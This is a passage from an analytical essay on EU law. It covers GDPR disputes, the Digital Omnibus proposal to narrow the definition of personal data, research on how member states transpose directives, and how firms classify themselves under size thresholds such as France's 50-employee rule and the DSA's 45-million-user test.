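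The EU may now widen the exceptions itself. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, agreed a position in October 2026 that would let websites measure their audience and keep devices secure, among other purposes, without consent. The Commission had also wanted users to set their choice once, for example in the browser. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the governments rejected this after opposition from Germany and France, among others.

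### Employment data under the GDPR

The GDPR removed the need for transposition, but its opening clauses still let member states write some of their own terms. One of these clauses, Article 88 on employees' data, was at issue in the CJEU's 2023 ruling on live-streamed lessons in Hesse. The ruling had implications for employers across Germany, because the federal data protection act contained almost the same sentence as the Hessian law. The federal government circulated a draft employee data act in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed the following month.

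Article 88 also covers collective agreements, including those between an employer and its works council, the elected body that represents the staff. In 2017 a German company tested new personnel software and copied employees' data to a server belonging to its American parent. The German company's agreement with the works council listed the data it could transfer, such as names and work telephone numbers. The company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. The chair of the works council sued for damages.

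In *K GmbH* (C-65/23), decided in December 2024, the CJEU held that agreements between an employer and a works council must satisfy the GDPR's general conditions, and that judges may review them in full. The company had argued that courts should leave the two parties some latitude over what is "necessary" because they know the workplace. The Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 in May 2025.

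### Journalism in Austria and Sweden

Article 85 of the GDPR requires states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to create exemptions for journalism where necessary. Without these exemptions, a politician could demand to see a reporter's notes. The article does not define journalism, but the CJEU had already interpreted the term broadly under the 1995 directive. *Satamedia* (2008) concerned a Finnish company that published the tax data of some 1.2 million people and sold the same data by text message. The court held that an activity is journalistic if its sole aim is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium and even for profit. The Finnish courts nevertheless decided that publishing the whole database went beyond journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted their decision in 2017.

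From May 2018, Austria exempted the journalistic work of media companies from nearly the whole GDPR, including supervision by the data protection authority. Someone whose private papers a newspaper had used could not complain to the authority, even if the public interest in them was weak. Austria's Constitutional Court struck down the exemption in December 2022. It found that the legislature could not give the media precedence in every case without weighing the interests involved, and gave the legislature until 30 June 2024 to replace the exemption. The replacement took effect on 1 July 2024. The court relied on Austria's own constitutional right to data protection, so the correction did not need the Commission or the CJEU.

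Sweden's data protection act provides that the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with the country's constitutional laws on press freedom and freedom of expression. Newspapers have this constitutional protection automatically. Other websites can get it by applying for a publication certificate, which the licensing authority grants if they meet formal conditions, such as naming a responsible editor and having a connection to Sweden. The authority does not check whether the applicant practises journalism.

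Companies that run people-search sites in Sweden obtained certificates. Anyone can use these sites to look up a person's address, age and household, and since 2014 the site Lexbase has let users search for people who have appeared in criminal cases. Residents have usually had no GDPR right to make these sites delete their entries. The exemption depends on holding a certificate rather than on doing journalism, though the term "journalism" has not changed. A database operator can get a certificate more easily than it could show that it does journalism.

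A constitutional amendment in 2019 allowed restrictions on databases that reveal health, ethnic origin and similar matters, but not on those that reveal addresses or criminal records. A Swedish district court asked the CJEU only in 2024 whether Article 85 permits the arrangement for a database of convictions. In February 2025, the Swedish Supreme Court applied the GDPR to the courts that supply such data, setting conditions on how they may hand over criminal judgments in bulk to a news agency that makes them searchable.

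These disputes ended sooner than most of those over employment and environmental directives, where the median was about 13 years. Spain's extra condition lasted about 3.8 years, Hesse's rule 4.9 years up to the CJEU's ruling, Austria's exemption 6.1 years and Germany's cookie rule 10.5 years. The narrow British reading of 2003 stood for 14 years until Nowak. The median of the five is 6.1 years, and the two rules that conflicted with the GDPR, Hesse's and Austria's, did not exceed it. Five well-known cases cannot show that regulations cause faster correction, particularly as the count omits Sweden. But regulations apply directly to private companies, which should shorten such disputes.

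### Whose data are they? The SRB case

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte after replacing the commenters' names with codes (pseudonymisation). Only the SRB could match a code to a name.

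Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed. The SRB argued that the coded comments were not personal data for Deloitte, so it did not have to disclose Deloitte as a recipient. The EU's General Court largely accepted this argument in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

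In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions are necessarily linked to the person who expresses them, so the comments did relate to the people who wrote them. It agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it could identify them at that point. It therefore had to tell them that Deloitte might receive the comments, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

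The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. It extended the relative approach of the Breyer case. The EDPS had treated coded data as personal for everyone as long as somebody held the key. Compared with that position, the ruling narrowed the term, but it can also be read as only spelling out what "identifiable" had meant since 2016. The case shows how hard it can be to tell narrowing from honest clarification when the court with the final say on a term is also refining it.

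### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

Two and a half months later, the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus and intended to simplify the EU's digital laws, kept the existing definition and added three sentences. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces those sentences.

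- Information is not personal for everyone merely because one entity can identify the person.
- For an entity that cannot identify the person, the same information "shall not be personal", considering the means that this entity is reasonably likely to use.
- Information does not become personal for the entity "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" of identification.

According to an accompanying recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of an EU law, an entity for which information is not personal therefore "in principle, does not fall within the scope" of the GDPR. Under a separate provision, the Commission could set the technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

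Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients. It replaces the names with codes, keeps the key to itself and sends the coded records to an analytics firm to study waiting times. The records still contain dates of birth, postcodes and admission dates, but the law forbids the firm to identify patients. Later the firm wants to sell its copy to an insurer, which could match 6,000 of the records with its own customer files.

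| Holder | Under the CJEU's case law | Under the Commission's text |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, which has the key | Personal | Personal |
| Firm, while it only analyses the records | Not personal, if it has no realistic way to identify patients | Not personal, on the same condition |
| Firm, when it sells to the insurer | Personal for the firm too, for the 6,000 patients whom the insurer can identify | Not personal for the firm |
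| Insurer, after matching | Personal for 6,000 patients | Personal for 6,000 patients |

In a 2023 case about the identification numbers of Scania lorries, the CJEU held that data from which the holder cannot identify anyone can become personal when the holder makes them available to somebody who can. The data are then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. The analytics firm would therefore need a lawful ground to sell health data, and it would struggle to find one. Under the Commission's recital, by contrast, passing on the information would make it personal "only for those third parties who have such means".

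The change would matter less at other points than the debate suggests. The hospital would still have to tell patients about the firm and justify sending it their records. Even without the change, the GDPR's security rules might not apply to the firm under the SRB ruling if hackers stole its copy before any sale. The word "merely" in the third sentence would give a court some room to hold the firm responsible if it had planned the sale from the start.

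The firm would also be the first to judge whether it has any realistic means of identifying patients. If it decided that it had none, it would not have to keep the records that a regulator would want to inspect. Patients could hardly check this decision, because they would have no right to ask the firm what data it holds. Some data protection authorities feared that the GDPR would become harder to enforce, according to *EU's revised personal data definition sparks debate over GDPR enforcement* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2025).

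### Arguments for and against

Supporters say that the text contains nothing new. *EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, traces the three sentences to the CJEU's case law and to the GDPR's recital 26, which explains when a person is identifiable. On this view, firms that cannot identify anyone gain legal certainty and have fewer pointless duties. The rule would also reward pseudonymisation, since a firm that strips out names today may still have most of the GDPR's obligations. The D9+ business federations (2026), which represent employers in eleven member states, counted the revised definition among the package's most important simplifications.

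The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, replied in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They welcomed much of the package, according to the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). But the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged the legislators to reject the new definition, which they thought departed from the case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They wrote that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data count as personal, because that would let it adjust the scope of the whole law.

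Both sides cite the same rulings, so the amendment's sentences can be compared with them. The first closely matches the SRB judgment. The second mostly follows it, but recital 26 covers means that the holder "or another person" might use, while the Commission's sentence covers only the entity itself. The third conflicts with the Scania ruling. The supporters' claim is therefore right about the opening of the amendment but wrong about the end, under which a company could pass data on to others without having any duties of its own.

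The Austrian campaign group noyb (2025) analysed a draft before publication, and in October 2026 it argued that the plan would have put even online advertising outside the GDPR. An advertising network may know a person only as a number attached to a browser, which it follows from site to site without learning a name. Recital 26 currently treats "singling out" a person as a way of identifying them, so the GDPR covers such networks. The Commission's text neither mentions nor abolishes singling out, and courts would still have to interpret "identify". The outcome noyb describes is therefore possible, but it does not follow from the text alone.

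Employees could also lose a practical tool, the right to request their own data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package as a whole would weaken workers' data rights.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits how far the EU legislature can amend data protection law. The Charter ranks above ordinary legislation and guarantees the protection of personal data. In 2014 the CJEU annulled an entire directive on storing telephone and internet records, partly for violating that right. It could also annul a definition that left the right with no substance. Three sentences about who can identify whom probably would not go that far, particularly since the CJEU itself accepts a relative test.

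Britain has debated a similar change. Under a government bill introduced in 2022 and revised in 2023, data would have counted as identifiable if the holder could identify the person. It would also have counted if a recipient could do so and the holder knew, or ought to have known, that the recipient would obtain the data. This would have covered the sale to the insurer in the example. The bill lapsed when parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the act that replaced it in 2025 did not change the definition.

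### Where the proposal stands

The new definition lost the governments' support within three months. On 20 February 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text that dropped the three sentences and the Commission's power to set criteria. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), dated 17 April, records that a majority of delegations wanted them removed. The business federations had protested without success.

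The presidency instead proposed a new Article 29a. It would move parts of the recitals on identifiability into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The opinion would not directly bind companies or national regulators, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case. The proposal would leave interpretation of the term to independent authorities, which had opposed the narrower definition.

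The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Germany would have liked an assessment of the package's effects first, according to Rudl. He calls the definition only outwardly unchanged, since the governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, mainly by accepting a company's legitimate interest as the legal ground, with a right to object. This would loosen companies' duties without narrowing the definition, so the data would still be covered by the GDPR.

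The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* reports that the civil liberties and industry committees, which share the main work, partly disagree. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) describes a June draft report that would delete several of the Commission's proposed relaxations. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded them by their effect on privacy and found that members of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, had proposed the most changes against users' rights, including limits on the scope of the law. noyb campaigns against the package, but the amendments it graded are public.

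Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. The package's companion amendments to the AI Act moved faster, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced their approval in June 2026. The narrower definition of personal data can become law only if Parliament adopts it, or something like it, and then persuades the governments that removed it in February and kept it out in October.

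## Statistical studies of how states carry out EU law

Measuring how common narrowed definitions are requires choosing a set of directives, reading the laws every state passed to carry them out, and counting those that fall short, including the ones nobody complained about. The work is slow and involves many languages, and few researchers have done it.

### Ninety cases in labour law

*Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib and colleagues, 2005) covers how the EU's 15 member states at the time carried out six labour directives from the 1990s, making 90 cases. The directives dealt with working time, parental leave, part-time work, written information about the job, and the protection of pregnant workers and of young workers. The team compared national law with each directive and interviewed more than 180 people from ministries, labour inspectorates and interest groups. They worked out when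 national law fully met the directive and when it became "essentially correct", with only minor details missing or wrong.

*Was bewirken EU-Richtlinien in der Sozialpolitik?* (Treib and Leiber 2006), a German summary by two members of the team, reports that states transposed directives fully and on time in ten of the 90 cases. In more than two thirds, full transposition came at least two years late. Fewer than a third met even the easier standard on time or nearly so, and each of the 15 states missed its deadlines by an average of a year or more. The size of the required changes can't explain most of this, since 47 of the 90 cases called for small changes to national law or none.

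Hartlapp and Falkner (2008), in *Problems of operationalisation and data in EU compliance research*, distinguished incorrect national measures from late ones. Years after the deadline, 44% of the measures still had flaws. In 19% of cases, the state's measures were not essentially correct when the research ended.

The 44% covers every kind of flaw, so a rest break set too short counts the same as a definition of "worker" that leaves out agency staff. Hartlapp and Falkner report that some governments notified laws whose scope they knew did not match the directive's, which is close to direct evidence of deliberate narrowing. Other governments notified bills that never became law, or old statutes that plainly needed changing. The paper gives no count of these tactics.

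### Why states failed

When the team began, there were two standard explanations for poor compliance. The "misfit" explanation was that states resist a directive more the further it departs from their existing law. The other was that transposition stalls where many political actors can block a bill. Falkner and Treib (2007), in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, write that both explained very little at best, and that no single factor explained compliance in all 15 countries. The team instead grouped the countries by their compliance habits.

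- Denmark, Finland and Sweden usually transposed on time and correctly, because officials treated compliance as a goal that outranks domestic quarrels.
- Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK weighed each directive afresh, and tended to break EU law when it clashed with the wishes of governing parties or large interest groups.
- France, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal tended to do nothing until the Commission intervened, and then often passed a law that was correct only on the surface.
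- Ireland and Italy later joined a fourth group with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. In these countries politics also shaped the statutes, and weak courts and inspectorates then left them unenforced.

The typology's groups come from the same cases that they explain, so it is better as a description than as a forecast. *Time to comply*, a re-analysis of the data, found that misfit does reduce timely compliance after all.

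If narrowing were mainly a political choice, the second group should supply most of the examples. Among the court cases on employment and environmental law, the British and Dutch ones fit this, but those against Portugal, Ireland and Italy do not. Some workers were also left out in Denmark and Sweden, which prefer to let unions and employers regulate working conditions through collective agreements. These agreements did not cover the whole workforce, so, as Falkner (2010) explains in *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States*, some workers could not go to court to assert rights that EU law gave them. This gap came from the choice of instrument, not from a legislature narrowing a definition.

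### What the Commission's statistics pick up

Most research on compliance relies on the Commission's own records. When a state transposes a directive, it sends the Commission a table matching each provision to a paragraph of national law, and the Commission logs the date. The Commission also publishes its infringement procedures.

The notification dates are a poor guide to when national law correctly implemented EU law. For the 90 labour cases, they imply an average delay of 18.5 months, but Hartlapp and Falkner put the average delay before national law was essentially correct at 34.8 months.

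Data on infringement procedures are better, but they heavily over-represent late notification. The Commission opened a procedure in 40 of the 42 cases in which a state had failed to notify in time, but in only 22 of the 43 in which a state's law was significantly wrong. Its internal rules called for a first letter within a year of the deadline and no more than a year between later stages. It met these limits in 31 of the 40 procedures over notification and in only one of the 22 over content. Late notification is easier to pursue because the Commission only has to check whether a state has sent in its table, while judging the table takes someone who knows the country's language and legal system. A former Commission official told the researchers that only a small fraction of the staff in social policy, a field with almost 90 directives, worked on labour law.

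The researchers found six states in breach of the part-time work directive, but the Commission's annual reports for 1991 to 2003 list no procedure against any of them. Dermod O'Brien, the retired part-time judge, had to bring his own claim under the same directive.

Even the list of procedures is incomplete. Hartlapp and Falkner, using only the annual reports, found a procedure for 60% of all breaches. Treib and Leiber put the share at 80%, because the original study also used interviews, press releases and other Commission records.

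Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, reached a much more favorable conclusion from similar data, finding "no evidence that the EU has a problem with noncompliance". Her database covers individual infringement cases from 1978 to 2017. It began when Commission officials offered her their own case files if she would not use the cases she had coded by hand from the annual reports, which did not add up to the Commission's published totals. She counts reasoned opinions, the second formal stage of a procedure, and compares them with the number of laws that states could have broken.

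Börzel and the labour researchers may both be right, since Börzel was mainly asking whether non-compliance has grown. If the Commission pursues about the same share of bad transpositions each year, a flat number of procedures is consistent with a high but stable error rate. But that share probably changes with the Commission's staff and priorities, so I think the trend is weak evidence of whether non-compliance has grown.

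She also writes that disputes over EU law are usually about its "scope of application", because governments tend to argue that a rule does not reach the case at hand or that the Commission has misunderstood what it requires. This remark is more relevant here than her totals, since one would expect such disputes if states find it easiest to resist a law by contesting what it covers. But her remark is about what governments argue, and it includes disputes over single cases as well as over the wording of a statute.

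### Recent figures

EU states still usually transpose directives late. According to the European Commission's 2025 notice *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, only Czechia had notified full transposition of one directive by the deadline, and the other 26 states got letters. Twenty-two states missed the 10 January 2026 deadline for a banking directive, and the Commission wrote to 17 that missed the 21 May 2026 deadline for the Single Permit Directive, which protects migrant workers. Older studies found similar delays. Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite research in which the Netherlands was late with 58% of directives adopted between 1995 and 1998, and over 75% of Italian measures were late, by two years on average. These figures don't measure how states handled definitions.

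In the first seven months of 2025 the European Commission opened 373 infringement cases and closed almost as many. It resolved 95% of cases before referring them to the CJEU. It also started 168 "pre-infringement dialogues", informal talks with a government before any formal letter, and solved the problem in two thirds of those it closed. These figures support the suspicion that the cases that reach the court are unrepresentative. They are less informative about how quickly cases are resolved, because a case that ends before referral may still have taken years.

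Tracking such figures over time has become harder. In an April 2026 resolution, *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*, the European Parliament regretted that the Commission had not published an annual monitoring report for 2024, which broke with a practice dating from 1983. The Commission now prefers yearly progress reports by each commissioner and a general overview.

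### Checking the law provision by provision

The Commission sometimes pays outside lawyers to report on whether national laws conform to a directive. In *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016) used these reports to study 65 directives in 27 states, covering the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs. For each directive and state, they calculated the share of relevant provisions that the state transposed correctly.

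The main result is that the Central and Eastern European countries that joined in 2004 or later were generally quicker to transpose directives than the older members, but the quality of their laws did not match their speed. Ranking countries by notification dates can therefore be misleading.

This method can detect a narrowed definition, because a lawyer who compares the two texts line by line should notice one, but it gives the definition no more weight than any other provision. Suppose a directive has 30 provisions. One state copies 29 of them but defines "worker" to exclude agency staff. Another state copies everything correctly except that it makes the rest break five minutes too short. Both states score 97%, although agency workers in the first state have lost the protection of all 29 other provisions.

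The choice of directives also depended on which reports were available. The analysis needed reports from 2007 to 2013 that covered all or most member states and explained each error they found. The Commission may be more likely to order a report where it already expects problems.

### A natural experiment with essential services

The EU's first cybersecurity directive, usually called NIS, came closer than any of these studies to isolating the effect of a definition. Adopted in 2016, it required "operators of essential services" in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water to manage the risks to their networks and report serious incidents. Each state decided which organisations these were by listing the services it considered essential, setting thresholds and identifying the organisations above them. EUbusiness (2019) gives the example of a state that treats water suppliers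 as operators if they distribute more than 5 million cubic metres a year, roughly the household use of 100,000 people. A state that doubled the threshold would exempt every supplier distributing between 5 and 10 million cubic metres.

The European Commission's *Assessing the consistency of the approaches taken by Member States* (2019) compared the resulting lists. The states identified between 20 and 10,897 operators each, with an average of 633, according to Agence Europe's *Commission is doing its best to monitor network security directive*. Each state considered between 12 and 87 services essential, with an average of 35.

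Population explains only part of the range. The highest count is about 545 times the lowest, while Germany has only about 170 times as many people as Malta. The average is also misleading because one state accounts for so much of the total. Even if all 28 states of the time had reported, the other 27 would have averaged only about 250.

A low count did not mean that a state had broken the rule, since the directive left the choice to the states. There was also no correct number that would show 20 to be too few. Some states widened coverage by adding sectors that the directive had not listed. The experiment therefore measures how much coverage varies when the states decide who is covered, not how many of them wanted to shrink it.

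The successor directive, NIS2, removed most of that choice. It covers organisations of the listed types that are at least medium-sized, which the EU defines as having 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. It covers some types whatever their size, and states can add certain smaller organisations.

The results so far are mostly about delay. States had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2. The Commission sent formal letters to 23 of them that November and reasoned opinions to 19 in May 2025. States also had to list the organisations covered by April 2025, which was hard to do properly without a national law. Even once the lists are complete, a before-and-after comparison will be hard to interpret, because NIS2 added many sectors at the same time as it changed the test for which organisations are covered. A cleaner check would be whether the gaps between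 similar countries have shrunk in a sector that the earlier rules already covered, such as drinking water.

The size rule has a cost of its own, since the organisation usually knows before the authority does whether it is covered.

### States that go further than the EU asks

EU states often go beyond the minimum a directive requires, which is called "gold-plating". Extending a rule's scope is one form of it. For example, an EU directive required cars to have a roadworthiness test every other year from their fourth year onwards. In 2006, only nine of 25 states had adopted that rule unchanged, while 14 required an earlier first test and ten required a test every year.

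Thomann and Zhelyazkova (2017), in *Moving beyond (non-)compliance*, looked for this pattern, which they call customisation, in 31 directives and 27 states. They too used the expert reports and coded each national provision as stricter than the EU's, looser, or neither. In environmental law, 63% of the 894 provisions they assessed were stricter on producers, sellers and the public. In justice and home affairs, 74% of 750 were less restrictive, which usually meant better treatment of refugees and other migrants than the EU required. For instance, one directive let states refuse a form of asylum protection to people who had committed certain crimes before arrival. Thirteen states left that exclusion out of their law, so their category of protected people was larger than the directive required.

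These percentages cover only provisions where the expert had commented on customisation, so they are not rates for EU law as a whole. The study warns that its set of cases is "neither complete nor representative". A lawyer hired to check conformity has more reason to comment when a law goes beyond the directive than when it merely matches it.

I still think the finding counts against the idea that states simply weaken the EU rules they receive. States mostly changed rules in the direction that EU law allowed. Environmental directives often permit stricter national rules, and many of the migration provisions do not permit harsher ones. Most states seem to have used the discretion they had, and most of the customisation occurred in laws that complied with EU law.

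Widening in one place doesn't cancel narrowing in another, however. A Portuguese worker outside the definition of collective redundancy gains nothing from Italy's extra duties on growers of genetically modified crops. A longer statute can also protect fewer people. In *Customizing Europe*, Thomann's earlier study of veterinary drug rules in four countries, the UK often added exemptions to keep its regulation as light as possible, so a researcher who counted rules would have recorded it as doing more.

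### What base rate the evidence supports

The methods differ in whether they would notice a narrowed definition at all.

| Measure | What researchers record | Does a narrowed definition show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification dates | When a state reports its law | No |
| Procedures over notification | States that have reported nothing, or only part | No |
| Procedures over content | Errors that the Commission found and pursued | Sometimes |
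| Provision scores (Zhelyazkova and colleagues) | Share of provisions transposed correctly | Yes, as one error among many |
| Customisation codes (Thomann and Zhelyazkova) | Stricter, looser or neither | Partly, mixed with changes to the duties themselves |
| Case studies (Falkner and colleagues) | Date and correctness of each law | Yes, unless it passes as a minor detail |
| Counts of covered organisations (NIS) | How many each state includes | Yes, if there is an expected number to compare |

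The case studies are the best basis for estimating how often national laws narrow a trigger term. Hartlapp and Falkner's figures imply that between 44% and 48% of the national laws had a substantive error, the higher figure being the 43 significantly wrong cases out of 90. The share with a narrowed trigger term must be lower, because many errors have nothing to do with who is covered, but none of these studies measures how much lower. If one error in ten were a narrowed term, about 5% of national laws would contain one, and if it were one in three, about 16%. Both fractions are guesses, and the evidence supports only an upper limit of just under half.

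The ceiling omits narrowing by courts and regulators after a country has passed a faithful statute, as happened to "personal data" in Britain. It also omits exclusions too small to count as significant, and the British clause on part-time judges might have looked like one of those. The figure comes from labour law in 15 countries in the 1990s, a field in which employers had money at stake and unions were watching. Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012) reviewed the research on compliance and found that it draws too heavily on environmental and social policy and seldom includes certain states. I would not apply the figure to banking or product safety without new evidence.

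Even if each state rarely narrowed terms, most directives would still have a narrowed term in at least one country. If each of 27 states had a 5% chance of narrowing a term in a given directive, independently of the others, this would happen to three in four directives.

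## Experiments and observations on how firms classify themselves

Firms that classify themselves leave fewer public records than states do, so the evidence on them comes from experiments with managers, statistics on firm size and, since 2023, the EU's laws on large online platforms. One of those laws requires companies to publish the user numbers that determine their duties.

### Leases under exact and vague rules

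Accounting offers an unusually clean test, because for decades American and international rules drew the same distinction in different words. A company that borrows money to buy a machine shows the loan on its balance sheet. If it leased the machine instead, it had to record the lease as debt only when the lease was so long that it amounted to a purchase. American rules counted a lease as a purchase if it ran for at least 75% of the machine's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the machine's value. Under international rules, the classification depended on whether the lease covered the "major part" of the machine's life, or the payments "substantially all" of its value.

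Suppose the machine lasts ten years and the lease runs for seven years and four months, or 73% of that time. The American rules set the line at 75%, so the company reports no debt if the payments are also low enough. Under the international rules, the finance chief has to argue that 73% is not "the major part" of the machine's life, and an auditor may well disagree.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested this kind of choice in two experiments with chief financial officers. The consultancy Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) describes the participants as nearly 100 US finance executives who judged hypothetical leases. Those working under the vaguer standard were less likely to report aggressively by keeping debt off the balance sheet, and they agreed with each other more.

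Both results are surprising, because exact rules are supposed to leave less to judgment and make companies easier to compare. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later paper on the same question, reviews earlier studies and concludes that managers tend to use exact rules to shape transactions to their advantage.

Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made the officers less aggressive under the exact standard but made no difference under the vague one. Brattle suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain the caution under vague standards. An executive who decided that 73% is not the "major part" would have to defend that judgment in court, whereas one who stayed under an exact 75% line could cite the line.

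Results from other studies are mostly similar. In *Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation*, an experiment with 96 final-year accounting students, participants chose the aggressive treatment more often under exact rules when they had a motive to do so. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and found that the effect of the type of standard depended on the type of auditor they faced. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (2012) compares the accounts of matched Fortune Global 500 companies for 2007 to 2009, some reporting under American rules and some under international ones, and finds strong evidence consistent with the experiments. The companies also differed in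 their home countries, courts and lenders, and matching can remove only part of that difference.

An "aggressive" classification isn't necessarily wrong. The company with the 73% lease read the American rule correctly and arranged its contract to fit. Some lawyers call this avoision, meaning conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The lease studies therefore show that exact wording encourages firms to arrange their contracts around the threshold. They are weaker evidence on whether firms misread terms, since an exact term leaves little to misread.

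Since 2019, both sets of rules have required companies to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, so companies now gain much less by staying under 75%.

### Vague wording when nobody checks

Experiments outside accounting give a less favourable picture of vague rules. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared legal rules, such as a fixed speed limit, with legal standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when people had no information about social norms (what others did or approved of), but different effects once the researchers introduced those norms.

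Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the lease studies. They argue that ambiguous rules give people "wiggle room" to bend them in their own interest, and that this opportunism weakens the norm for everyone.

The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that the finance executives expected someone to check their choices. Auditors, investors and courts examine company accounts, and a vague standard lets them challenge a convenient reading. Without that scrutiny, a vague standard just lets companies choose the reading that suits them. Jamal and Tan's finding that the auditor mattered fits this explanation. The finding on audit committees fits less well, because a strong committee made no difference under the vague standard, though the executives may have been thinking more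 about courts than about their own directors.

All of these experiments concern individuals making one decision with little at stake. In a company, the same decision passes through lawyers, a finance department and perhaps the board, and millions of euros may depend on it. It is hard to say which way these differences would push the result.

### French firms that stop at 49

Many French labour laws, including the requirement to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this threshold costs.

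Their method starts from a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without a threshold, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases, with slightly fewer firms at 50 workers than at 49. With a threshold at 50, a firm that would otherwise have 52 workers may earn more by staying at 49 and avoiding the duties, so firms pile up just below 50 and are scarce just above it. The gap widens as the duties cost more, because firms will give up more growth to avoid them. The researchers used this pattern to estimate that the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, a figure Garicano and colleagues also report in the published version. For a firm with 50 workers, this is a little more than one extra salary.

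Even a modest burden can therefore lead firms to avoid a definition if they are close enough to the line that avoiding it costs little. But a firm that would naturally employ 400 people will not shrink to 49 to escape a 2.3% tax.

Headcounts alone don't show how a firm stayed under 50 employees. The owner may have turned down work, moved people into a second company, used agency staff or interpreted "employee" narrowly. Workers lose the protection in every case, but only the last method narrows the definition. The others change the firm instead, which is legal and much harder for a court to correct.

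### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on illegal content and other risks online, sets extra duties for "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Each provider publishes its own user count, and the European Commission then designates the services that qualify. Companies published their first counts by 17 February 2023, and the Commission made its first designations on 25 April.

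The German fashion retailer Zalando disputed its user count. Its website sells Zalando's own stock alongside goods from other sellers in a "Partner Programme", and only the partners' goods make it an online platform under the DSA. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU retailers get online platforms regulation clarification*, Zalando published figures of about 83.3 million users for the whole site and about 30.8 million for the programme. It calculated the second figure as 37% of the first because partners accounted for 37% of sales. The Commission used the larger figure.

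Zalando sued the European Commission on 27 June 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando*), arguing first that it was not a platform because it checks and edits what partners write about their products. The General Court, the EU's lower court, answered that the information still came at least partly from the partners. It also held that anyone who sees a partner's product counts as a user, even without buying anything. Because Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen partners' products, the Commission could treat them all as having done so (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025).

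A simple calculation supports the court on the number of users, though not on its method. If 37% of the products are partners' and each visitor looks at two chosen at random, the chance that at least one is a partner's is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, which gives 50 million users. Real shoppers don't choose at random, and some may look only at Zalando's own stock. But shoppers look at more than two products, so a true figure below 45 million is unlikely.

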